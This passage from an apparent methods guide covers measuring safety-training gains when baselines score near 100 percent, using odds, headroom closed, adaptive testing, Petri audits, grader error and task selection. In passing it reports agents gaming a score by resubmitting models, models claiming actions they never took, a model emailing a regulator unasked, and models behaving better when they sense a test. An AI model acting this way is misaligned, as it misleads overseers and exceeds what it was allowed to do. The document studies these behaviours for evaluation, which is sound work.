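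Converting points to odds cannot recover information that the tasks did not provide. On the honesty set, the odds ratio is 2.6 for a tuned score of 98, 5.2 for 99, and infinite for 100, so the result on a single task can double the estimate or make it meaningless.

### When a method seems to help weak models more

Suppose a training method triples the odds of an honest answer in every model. The results still look very different depending on the baseline (our own arithmetic):

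| Baseline | After training | Gain in points | Odds ratio | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 | 3 | 50% |
| 80% | 92.3% | 12.3 | 3 | 62% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 3 | 66% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 3 | 66% |

The method raises the weakest model's score by about 38 times as many points as the strongest model's. However, it multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor, and it removes a slightly larger share of failures in the strong models. If each model answered 100 tasks, the improvements in the two strongest would usually not be statistically significant, and a careless writer would conclude that the method works only on weak models.

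Anyone who claims that a method helps one group of models more should therefore say which scale they used. If the method improves one model and makes another worse, it helps the first model more on any scale, because changing the scale can't turn a decline into a gain.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, gives a real example where the change is for the worse. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were truthful or deceptive, and a simulated user then contradicted each answer. After the contradiction, the share of "truthful" verdicts rose by 15 points in DeepSeek V3, from 52.5 to 67.5 percent, but by only 4 points in GPT-4.1, from 92.5 to 96.5 percent. Although GPT-4.1 had the smallest point change of the six, we calculate that its odds of a "truthful" verdict rose the most, by a factor of 2.2 compared with 1.6 to 2.0 for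 the others.

Jittham also reports Cohen's h, which stretches the ends of the scale less than odds do. By this measure GPT-4.1 again ranks last, at 0.18, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 for the other models. The ranking thus changes easily with the scale. Because the change in GPT-4.1 was not significant (p = 0.126), the data do not show that it was either the most or the least affected model.

### Headroom closed

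Headroom closed expresses an improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{tuned score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A value of 1 means the tuned model reached the top score, 0 means no change, and a negative value means a decline. On pass/fail tasks, the value equals the relative fall in the failure rate, so a rise from 95 to 99 percent closes 0.8 of the headroom and a rise from 50 to 54 percent closes 0.08.

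The measure is easy to understand and puts benchmarks with different baselines on one scale, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is near the ceiling. On 100 tasks, changing the result on one task moves it by 0.02 if the baseline fails 50 tasks and by 0.2 if the baseline fails 5. Suppose tuning repairs 60 percent of the failures in both cases and causes no new ones. The exact 95 percent interval for the share repaired is 45 to 74 percent with 30 repairs out of 50, and 15 to 95 percent with 3 out of 5 (our own arithmetic).

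Noise alone can look like a large gain when gains are measured as a fraction of headroom. If a model has a 95 percent chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and a team grades it twice without training it in between, the two scores typically differ by about 3 points, which is 0.6 of the 5-point headroom. For a model with a 50 percent chance, the typical difference is about 7 points, but that is only 0.14 of the 50-point headroom.

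Headroom closed also has a lower limit that depends on the baseline, although its upper limit is always 1. The lower limit is −1 for a baseline of 50 percent and −19 for a baseline of 95 percent. This can distort an average over several benchmarks. If a model rises from 50 to 75 percent on one benchmark and falls from 95 to 92 on another, the two values are 0.5 and −0.6. Their average is slightly negative, even though the gain was 25 points and the loss was three.

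### An Anthropic study that used headroom closed

Chen and colleagues, in a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, scored their AI research agents by the share of headroom closed. For each misbehaviour, they took the geometric mean over the benchmarks whose scores the agents could see. The geometric mean of three values is the cube root of their product, and it is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. A method that closes none of the headroom on any one benchmark scores zero overall.

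The best methods that passed the ability tests achieved these scores:

| Misbehaviour | Tuned model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
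| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

(Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success, prompt injection means obeying instructions hidden in the material a model processes, and jailbreaks are tricks that get a model to fulfil harmful requests.)

For each misbehaviour, the researchers considered only models whose baselines on all the benchmarks were between 0.05 and 0.9, and chose the one with the most room to improve. Before admitting a benchmark, they separately checked that its labels were correct, how much it overlapped with other benchmarks, how long it took to run and whether it elicited the intended behaviour. Choosing models this way makes sense for a study of whether agents can find useful training methods, but it means that the results come from small models, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, with a lot to gain. Readers also can't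 use the percentages to rank the misbehaviours by difficulty, because the benchmarks differ and, in most cases, the models do too.

The limit of 0.9 prevents most, but not all, of the score's instability near the ceiling. The researchers required at least 25 graded samples per benchmark. With 25 samples and a baseline of 0.88, there are three failures, and each accounts for a third of the headroom. The average benchmark had about 200 samples, which at the same baseline gives 24 failures that each account for about 4 percent (our arithmetic).

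The winning score for each misbehaviour was the best of roughly 150, which biases it upward, as Chen and colleagues point out. The researchers caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

The hidden benchmarks are better evidence because the agents could not optimise for them. The researchers report these results as plain scores instead of headroom closed. The top-ranked method beat the baseline for all ten misbehaviours. A sign test, which treats each comparison as a coin toss, gives a p-value of 0.002, so the overall direction is convincing even if some of the individual differences are small. For further tests, the researchers chose whichever leading method had the highest hidden score, so the hidden scores of the chosen methods are slightly inflated. An automated multi-turn audit, which played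 no part in the choice, also favoured the tuned models in almost every comparison.

In another experiment, an agent created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent's best attempt closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. Both results start from the same baseline and use the same audit, so points, odds and headroom closed all rank them in the same order.

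### Smaller differences at higher scores

Two studies of training models on text about AI show how hard it can be to tell a weaker effect from a compressed one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and gave some of them extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well or badly. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Without the extra documents, the model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time on the main set of questions. The figure was 51 percent with documents about badly behaved AI and 9 percent with documents about well-behaved AI.

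In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a follow-up with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on documents about good behaviour and another on documents about bad behaviour, all from the same collection, and gave a third copy none of these documents. They then taught all three to reason. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three scores were much higher.

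The documents may have had a similar effect that looked smaller because percentage gains shrink near the ceiling, though OpenAI does not offer this explanation. After further training, and with a prompt that asked for good behaviour, Tice and colleagues' models chose the aligned action 66 percent of the time without the additional documents and 91 percent with the documents about well-behaved AI. By our calculation, that 25-point gain is an odds ratio of 5.2. If OpenAI's untreated copy had scored 95 percent, the same odds ratio would have raised the score by only four points, to 99 percent.

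The effect itself may also have been weaker. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (word fragments) of synthetic documents, whereas the main experiment by Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion. OpenAI's model also underwent a different kind of training afterward and reasoned before it answered. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare odds ratios and their confidence intervals, or give both kinds of model harder questions.

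Compression cannot explain the results on other tests. It shrinks the differences between scores but preserves their order, and on one chat benchmark the copy trained on bad behaviour acted better than the copy trained on good behaviour. On that benchmark and on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, both copies did substantially better than the untreated one, so the untreated copy's scores had left room for improvement. OpenAI suggests that any document about misalignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model and so help it learn good behaviour later. On realistic agent tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. Compression therefore remains a possible explanation only for the multiple-choice results.

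### Does headroom predict gains?

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* reports a correlation of only 0.047 between headroom and gain, and concludes that ceiling effects are only a minor contributor to the differences between results. If they explained most of those differences, gains should be larger where there is more headroom. The average baseline ranged from 0.70 on common-sense questions to 0.97 on mathematics, so the study covered both ample and very small headroom.

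This is evidence against blaming the ceiling for every disappointing result. But a ceiling limits the largest possible gain, and it affects the average gain only if many attempts would otherwise exceed it. The study measured the change from one prompt revision to the next. If most revisions change little, the ceiling rarely limits them, and gains will hardly depend on headroom. The type of task also explained little of the variation, only 0.3 percent after accounting for headroom.

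In mathematics, too, the tests could show a large drop but not a large gain, because the baseline of 0.97 left room to improve by at most 3 points. Revisions that added general instructions, such as "make sure to" or "do not", did 10.3 points worse than other revisions. Most of this difference came from one of the two mathematics sets, and the data are observational, so the instructions may not have caused all of it.

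Jittham tested for a ceiling more directly, by checking whether models that already labeled most reviews truthful changed fewer correct answers under pressure. The correlation was −0.16 (p = 0.77). With only six models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.70. Jittham calls the result inconclusive and recommends using at least 15 to 20 models.

Testing more models might not be enough, because a high share of "truthful" verdicts does not limit how many correct answers a model can give up. GPT-4.1 was right about 56 percent of the reviews at first and abandoned its correct answer on 13 percent, so it could have abandoned many more. The figures also seem inconsistent. On average, 19.4 percent of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1 percent from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by 13.3 points, but the reported fall is 6.3. A better test would vary only the headroom,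 for example by grading one baseline and its tuned version on easy and hard variants of the same tasks.

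## Why a baseline scores near 100 percent, and how to restore room

A baseline of 95 out of 100 may mean that the model really is honest. It may also mean that the tasks are too easy, that the pass rule hides differences between answers, that the grader makes mistakes, or that the model behaves well because it recognises a test. Each cause has its own sign and remedy:

| Cause | Sign | Remedy | Cost |
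|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks too easy | The model fails in longer or subtler situations | Harder tasks, multi-turn audits | Writing time, harder grading |
| Pass rule too coarse | Passing answers differ visibly in quality | Graded scores, answer probabilities | Checking the scale against human judgement |
| Grader errors | A careful reader disagrees with the verdicts | Better grader, removal of faulty tasks | Reading answers by hand |
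| Model recognises the test | Its reasoning mentions a test, or cues change its behaviour | More realistic scenarios | Computing, less control over the scenario |
| Behaviour already present | Failures stay rare after the other repairs | Another behaviour, a weaker model, a test for harm | A different research question |

### Tasks that are too easy

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, explains how much a task of a given difficulty can tell about a test-taker. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes a task as

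$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability (in this case, its honesty), $b$ is the task's difficulty, and $a$ is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates better models from worse ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time.

If training raises $\theta$ slightly, the pass probability rises at a rate of $a\,p(1-p)$. That rate is highest at 50 percent and close to zero near 100. The square of this rate, divided by the random variation in the verdict, $p(1-p)$, is the Fisher information:

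$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50 percent, 0.0475 at 95 percent and 0.0099 at 99 percent. For tasks with equal discrimination, one task that the model passes half the time is therefore about as informative as five that it passes 95 percent of the time, or 25 that it passes 99 percent of the time.

The gap is wider for large improvements, because tuning makes an easy task even easier. Suppose training triples the odds of passing, and each model answers each task once. By our calculation, detecting this improvement with 80 percent power takes about 55 tasks if the baseline has a 50 percent chance of passing each task, and about 470 if it has a 95 percent chance.

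These figures concern the pass rate on each task, not the average over the set. If the model always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, the average is also 50 percent, but a slight improvement would not change the result on any task, though a large one could.

### Choosing tasks by their information

Adaptive tests use this principle to pick questions for each test-taker. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark questions from the results of 102 language models. Their program gives a new model one question, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and picks the remaining question that is most informative at that level. The next question is usually easier after a wrong answer and harder after a right one.

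They tested this on saved versions of six models from different points in pre-training. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures the same ability. With 50 questions per benchmark, their method's predictions were off by 8.8 places on average, compared with 15.2 for the plain score on random questions. With 500 questions, the gap narrowed to 8.3 against 9.1.

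Adaptive selection also postponed the ceiling. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's plain score no longer rose consistently during the last 30 percent of its training, but its ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising to the end. The flat score was therefore at least partly due to the questions rather than a plateau in training.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six well-chosen prompts out of 5,694 ranked ten new models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, however, random prompts did as well. On SafetyBench, random selection needed about 556 questions to reach a correlation of 0.9, while the adaptive method had not reached it after 3,000.

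The same study reports that ability estimates can separate models at the ceiling. On a set of 1,000 hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, and their ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe answers and a score of 0.999 means one, so the plain counts already distinguish those two models. The ability scale stretches differences near the top, much as odds do, but it ranks the models almost exactly as the plain score does on every benchmark and cannot reveal failures that the set did not produce.

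A team with 100 private honesty tasks rarely has results from dozens of other models, so it cannot estimate these parameters well. But it can sample several answers per task from its baseline and look for tasks with middling pass rates. Tasks the baseline passes slightly less than half the time are ideal, since the team hopes the model will improve.

If there are too few of these, the team has to write harder ones. In the honesty example, the team could hide the two skipped checks deep in a long log, or have the user announce that the release is ready before asking. Expertise seems to help, since Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better. The main risk is that a harder task tests something else. For example, a model could fail the honesty test only because it overlooked a line on page 40 of the log.

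### Multi-turn audits with Petri

Some misbehaviour appears only after a long exchange, so single-prompt tests miss it. Petri is an open-source tool for testing models in such exchanges. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and handed it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluation group, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

A Petri audit uses three models. The auditor receives a short "seed instruction" describing what to test, then invents a scenario, plays the user, and simulates the computer environment, including any tool output. The target is the model under test. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores it, usually from 1 to 10. In the audits by Chen and colleagues, the judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so every extra turn gave the target another chance to fail.

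The extra room can reflect real failures. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made Petri's scenarios longer, less blunt and more like ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.8 then more often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, because the long tasks gave it more opportunities to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful steps inside routine work. In the standard audits of the same seeds, the auditor stated the harm openly and the model refused.

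Petri has several costs for a before-and-after comparison:

- The auditor improvises, so the baseline and the tuned model face different conversations even with the same seed. This weakens the pairing, and the team should run several audits per seed and compare the averages.
- The number of transcripts exaggerates the evidence. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target and three judges scored each transcript. That makes 1,086 scores per target, but only 181 different seeds.
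- Results can depend on the material that the auditor receives, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns. The auditor, its instructions and any background documents must stay the same before and after tuning.
- The absolute score means little. Anthropic points out that it depends on how many seeds could plausibly elicit the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

Anthropic's advice on writing seeds includes trying drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If even those models pass, the scenario probably offers no real temptation. If they fail and the baseline passes, the scenario works and the baseline handles it well.

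### Pass rules that are too coarse

A pass/fail rule treats all passing answers as equal. The scale that Chen and colleagues used for jailbreaks gives 1 for a clear refusal, 2 to 4 for a refusal that leaks some help, 5 to 7 for meaningful partial help and 8 to 10 for concrete, usable help. If a team counted every score below 5 as a pass, a model that leaked a little help every time would have a 100 percent pass rate. Fine-tuning could stop all the leaks without changing that rate.

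Graded scores make such improvements visible. Suppose the average falls from 2.4 to 1.8 over 100 tasks, and the per-task changes have a standard deviation of 1.5. The improvement is then four standard errors (our own arithmetic), although the pass rate may not rise. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that converting graded safety judgements to yes or no discards information about severity. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores, so adaptive testing does not require that conversion.

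For multiple-choice and other short-answer questions, the team can also measure the probability that the model assigns to each option. A rise from 60 to 95 percent for the honest option shows a change even though the most likely answer stays the same. The team needs access to these probabilities, which it has if it tunes an open model but may not have if it uses a commercial service. The method works poorly for long answers because a model can word the same honest reply in many ways.

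A finer scale also has a ceiling, because a model that always gets the best grade can't score any better. On a scale where lower is better, a fall from 3 to 2 is an improvement only if a person reading both answers would prefer the one graded 2.

### Errors by the grader

Suppose a grader passes a share $s$ of the good answers and wrongly passes a share $f$ of the bad ones. A model with a true pass rate of $p$ then gets an observed score of

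$$\text{observed} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If a grader accepts every good answer but also half of the bad ones, a model whose answers are good 80 percent of the time will score 90 percent. The measured improvement will also be half the true one, because the observed change is the true change multiplied by $s-f$, where $s$ is the fraction of good answers the grader accepts and $f$ is the fraction of bad answers it accepts. If tuning makes the model perfect, the score rises by 10 points instead of 20.

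An overly strict grader makes the baseline appear to have more room for improvement than it does. If the grader wrongly fails 3 percent of good answers, a perfect model scores 97 percent. A baseline that scores 95 percent then has a true pass rate of about 98 percent, and on a 100-task set, about three of its five apparent failures are the grader's mistakes. If the grader makes the same mistakes every time, tuning can turn only about two failures into passes. If it makes them at random, even a perfect tuned model will be marked as failing about three tasks, mostly ones that the baseline passed, and these count as losses.

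Two graders can agree on the average score and still differ widely on how much a change in wording affects it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open models with various introductory sentences. They graded the answers once with a keyword rule and once with a language model. For the original requests, the compliance rate was 17.9 percent under the keyword rule and 18.0 percent under the language model. When the introduction described the situation as real, the rate fell by 5.8 points under the language model but only 0.6 under the keyword rule. Of 140 effects, 21 were significant with the language model as grader and one with the keyword rule. The language model may also have made mistakes, but a team that used only the keyword rule would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered.

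Some errors come from the tasks themselves, such as an answer key that marks the wrong option as correct. Hofmann and colleagues checked the questions their method selected against MMLU-Redux, which labelled errors in the MMLU exam. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 known mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Adaptive selection avoids such questions because they have low discrimination, meaning better models are not much more likely to "pass" them.

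An error rate of 0.75 percent hardly matters for a model that scores 70 percent, but it would take up three quarters of the headroom above a baseline of 99 percent.

The most direct check is to read the answers. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. That is enough to find a badly broken grader, but even if all 25 verdicts are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 11 percent (our calculation, at 95 percent confidence). In the honesty example, a person could read all 100 answers, five failures and 95 passes, in an afternoon.

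The grader's instructions matter too. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand and compared several ways of using a judge model. A judge that scored one quality at a time agreed more closely with the human labels than Petri's default judge, which scores all qualities at once. Scoring them separately requires one call to the judge for each quality instead of a single call.

### When the model recognises the test

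A model might pass because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term covers both the ability to tell tests from real use and the tendency to behave differently as a result, and the two are easy to confuse.

Current models can clearly distinguish test transcripts from real ones. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial model family the newest model did best.

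The exact scores depend on the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that all the models tended to judge conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. The model that wrote the transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variance in the ratings of real transcripts.

Smaller open models are worse at telling test prompts from real ones. In Nayan and colleagues' study, 24 of 37 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. When the researchers separated a prompt's purpose from its format, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had seemed aware were recognising little more than the format of an exam question. But a model may hold more information than its answers show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of six open models distinguished test prompts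 from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

There is less evidence on how much this ability raises scores. In the experiment with introductory sentences, telling the models that a grader would assess their answers lowered compliance with harmful requests from 18.0 to 13.2 percent, which raised the average pass rate from 82.0 to 86.8 percent. Telling them that the situation was real lowered compliance even more, to 12.2 percent, so the improvement may come from any hint that an answer has consequences, rather than from being graded. If so, a test score need not overstate how safely models behave in real use. Li and colleagues also point out that awareness of a test can lower scores, since a model may misbehave because it believes that nothing in a simulation matters.

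Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of the tasks as tests and always behaves well on those. If it scores 95 percent overall, it passes only 75 percent of the tasks it does not recognise. A team cannot tell from the AUROC figures whether its model behaves this way, because those figures do not measure whether the model acts on what it notices. They show only that a high score on artificial tasks is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it looks.

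**More realistic tests.** Petri audits are easy to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed each target model an audit transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the audit in 14 percent of comparisons, Sonnet 4.6 in 10 percent, Opus 4.8 in 2 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1 percent. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time.

To make the audits more realistic, the auditor wrote several versions of each message. A copy of the target model criticised them, the auditor revised them, and the copy picked the most realistic. The audits then won 23, 26, 7 and 6 percent of the comparisons, respectively. The process cost about as much as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235, and the audits drifted further from their seed instructions. For coding tasks, placing the target inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code also helped,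 and combining the two methods worked best.

Greater realism does not always create headroom. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the standard audits involved drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios did not provoke them.

Anthropic saw a similar result with an earlier set of changes, which reduced how often Claude models voiced suspicion of a test by a median of 47 percent. Most targets misbehaved about as often as before, which is mild evidence that suspicion had not caused their good scores. Several models took fewer unrequested actions, but judging by the transcripts, this was apparently because they overlooked the opportunity, which now came later and among ordinary material. A model that never notices the temptation passes without showing whether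 it is honest, so a team should check that the target at least reached the point where the temptation appears.

Another option is to start from real material. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that begin with a transcript of an actual coding session and let the auditor continue it for several turns. The scenario then includes details that an auditor would struggle to invent. But the team needs suitable transcripts, and most ordinary sessions contain no temptation to lie.

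Tuning can also change a model's evaluation awareness. If honesty training makes the model better at spotting tests, the score may rise without any change in how the model behaves in real use. When Chen and colleagues worked with larger models, they rejected any training method that increased signs of evaluation awareness.

### When the behaviour is already there

Sometimes the model passes hard, realistic and well-graded tasks because it already behaves well. Harder tasks may then produce a few failures, but in situations too strange to matter. The team has three reasonable options.

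A team can choose a different behaviour, ideally one that users or earlier audits have already caught the model getting wrong. It can also test the training method on a weaker model, such as an earlier version of the same model. The conclusion is then about the method, and whether it carries over to the stronger model is a separate question. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed on small models kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, on hidden benchmarks for all ten misbehaviours. That is encouraging, but the larger models also had room to improve.

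Third, a team training for some other purpose can keep the model and the behaviour and test for harm using a non-inferiority margin.

### The trap of keeping only failed tasks

An obvious way to get a low baseline is to run the model on many tasks and keep only the ones it fails. Suppose the model has a 95 percent chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks. It will fail about 50 on the first run, so its recorded score on those tasks is zero.

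Now the team tunes the model in a way that has no effect and runs it on the 50 tasks. It passes about 47 or 48 of them, and the McNemar test gives a p-value of around one in 100 trillion. The tasks were no harder than the others; the model had just been unlucky on them. This is called regression to the mean, where cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be closer to average when measured again.

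The size of the illusion depends on how much the tasks really differ. If $\bar q$ is the average failure rate and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates between tasks, the baseline's expected failure rate on a second run of the failed tasks is

$$\bar q + \frac{\tau^2}{\bar q}$$

If all tasks are equally hard, the baseline fails only the original 5 percent of the selected tasks when it runs them again. If it always fails the same 50 tasks, it fails 100 percent of them again, and the selection is sound. Most sets lie somewhere in between. For example, a set might have 950 easy tasks with a 98 percent pass rate and 50 hard ones with a 40 percent pass rate. One run produces about 49 failures, 19 of them on easy tasks. When the unchanged model runs those 49 tasks again, it passes 62 percent of them (our own arithmetic).

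The cure is to select tasks with one set of answers and measure both models with fresh ones:

1. Draw several answers per task from the baseline, and choose tasks by their results.
2. Set these answers aside. They must not count toward the baseline's score.
3. Draw new answers from the baseline on the chosen tasks, and use them as the "before" score.
4. Tune the model and draw its answers on the same tasks.

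In the mixed example, a team could draw five answers per task and keep the tasks with at least two failures. This would again leave about 49 tasks, but 46 of them would be hard, and the baseline's fresh score would be about 44 percent. In the example where every task has a 95 percent pass rate, the same rule would keep about 23 tasks, and the fresh score would still be 95 percent, so the team would learn before training that its selection had not made the set harder.

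Ahlqvist and colleagues took the same precaution when they let an auditor try many versions of a conversation and picked the most realistic one. They chose it by comparing the versions with one set of real transcripts, then scored it against another set. With Sonnet 4.6, the chosen versions won 18 percent of the comparisons with the second set, while audits with criticised and revised messages won 28 percent.

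Sampling fresh answers does not remove faulty tasks, because the baseline fails them every time. If the grading rule is wrong on 1 percent of 1,000 tasks and the baseline scores 95 percent, about ten of the 50 failed tasks are faulty. Selecting only the failed tasks therefore raises the share of faulty ones from 1 to 20 percent, so somebody has to read every selected task.

### Fairness to other models and to ordinary use

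A test set made of tasks that one model failed puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each have 50 tasks out of 1,000 that they always fail, and their failures are unrelated. On the 50 tasks that A fails, A scores zero and B scores about 95 percent, although the two models are equally good overall. Sampling new answers doesn't remove this bias, because A fails those tasks every time. Such a set is therefore unsuitable for ranking A against B.

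The same problem can affect the tuned model, since it differs slightly from the baseline. After the medical training by Cho and colleagues, for example, gains and losses on unrelated questions almost cancelled out. A set of only the baseline's failures would show the gains and miss the losses, so training that only changed which questions the model got wrong would look like a success. To guard against this, the team can include a random sample of the tasks that the baseline passed, or tune a second copy of the model on unrelated data and measure how much that copy improves on the chosen tasks.

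The sample of passed tasks also lets the team estimate the effect of tuning on the whole collection. In the mixed example, the chosen tasks are about 5 percent of the collection, so if tuning raises their pass rate from 44 to 80 percent, the overall score rises by only about 1.8 points. The team should report both the change in pass rate on the chosen tasks and its effect on the overall score, together with any change on the sample of passed tasks, weighted by its share of the collection.

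Selecting tasks for how much information they provide has the same side effect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that the pass rate on the selected questions may differ from the rate on the full benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues stress that difficulty estimates hold only for the group of models that produced them. The estimates also go out of date. In Hofmann and colleagues' method, all questions that none of the original models could answer get the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot rank those questions by difficulty for a stronger model.

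Selecting a kind of situation is often better than selecting individual tasks. If the baseline tends to hide skipped checks when the user is in a hurry, the team can write 100 new tasks with hurried users and run both models on them. Because these tasks weren't selected by their verdicts, the baseline's score won't rise on a rerun just because earlier failures were due to chance, and the tasks are fairer to other models. The team can also describe the situation the result applies to and estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. The team may read a pattern into a handful of failures, but the baseline's score on the new tasks will soon show whether the pattern was real.

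## Checks to run before training

Once a team has graded its baseline, it can calculate whether the held-out set can show an improvement. This takes a few lines of arithmetic and no training, so the team can still fix the set before running a comparison that could not show one.

Sethi recommends publishing the number of baseline errors next to the number of tasks, and redesigning any comparison that has fewer baseline errors than its statistical test requires. The procedure below extends that advice to fine-tuning by allowing for tasks that the baseline passes but the fine-tuned model fails.

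### The procedure

1. Fix the tasks, the grader, the sampling settings and the statistical test. If several tasks reword one scenario, treat them as a single task from here on.
2. Run the baseline K times on every task and keep each verdict, not only the total.
3. Count the tasks with at least one failed answer. This count is the error budget, because a task that the baseline passed K times out of K cannot get a better average after tuning.
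4. Compute the best p-value that a perfect tuned model could reach. Such a model improves every task in the error budget and loses none, so the exact test gives 2 × 0.5 to the power of the budget.
5. If that p-value is below 0.05, compute the power for the gain the team hopes for, with a realistic allowance for losses.
6. Report "cannot show a gain" if the best p-value is 0.05 or higher, "unlikely to show one" if the power is below 80 percent, and "adequate" otherwise.
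7. Redesign the set or proceed to training, and record the plan.

In pseudocode:

```
rates  = share of the K baseline answers that pass, for each task
budget = number of tasks with rate < 1
best_p = min(1, 2 * 0.5^budget)

if best_p >= 0.05:
    report "cannot show a gain"
else:
    hits = 0
    repeat 10,000 times:
        gains  = binomial(budget, share_repaired)
        losses = binomial(tasks - budget, share_broken)
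        if gains > losses and exact_p(gains, losses) < 0.05:
            hits = hits + 1
    if hits / 10,000 < 0.80:
        report "unlikely to show a gain"
    else:
        report "adequate"
```

The team has to supply two guesses: the share of failed tasks that tuning will repair and the share of passed tasks that it will break. The guesses matter a great deal. This table gives the error budget needed for 80 percent power (our own arithmetic):

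| Failed tasks that tuning repairs | No losses | One loss | Two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 80% | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 50% | 15 | 19 | 24 |
| 25% | 31 | 40 | 49 |

When each task has several answers, "repaired" means the task's average rises. This shortcut is crude when failures are scattered thinly across tasks, because an unchanged model might pass those tasks on the next run. In that case, the team should simulate individual answers by drawing K verdicts per task for each model from assumed pass rates, then run the planned test on the task averages.

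Jarmak advises calculating power for the smallest improvement that would change a decision, not the one the team would like to report. If the company would adopt the tuned model only when it removes at least half of the dishonest answers, the team should calculate power for a 50% reduction. Writing this threshold down beforehand stops the team from redefining success once it has seen the score.

The written plan should name the test, the significance level, K, the grader version, the target gain and the conclusion the team will draw from a flat result. Calculating power afterward from the observed gain can't replace this plan. Jarmak explains that this calculation mostly restates the p-value, since a small observed gain always yields low power.

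One of Jarmak's evaluation programs enforces a similar rule automatically. It compares a system with a series of deliberately weakened versions, and if the team has tested too few versions to place the result, the program stops with an error instead of giving a verdict. A team could likewise set up its training script to block a job when the held-out set cannot show a gain.

### An example with 40 tasks

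Suppose a team has 40 honesty tasks and draws five answers to each from the baseline. Of the 200 answers, 195 (97.5 percent) pass.

If all five failures fall on one task, the error budget is one, because even a perfect tuned model can improve only that task, and the lowest possible p-value is 1. If the failures fall on five different tasks, the budget is five and the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625. Every other arrangement gives a lowest p-value between these two. The procedure therefore returns "cannot show a gain" wherever the failures fall, and the team does not go on to the power calculation.

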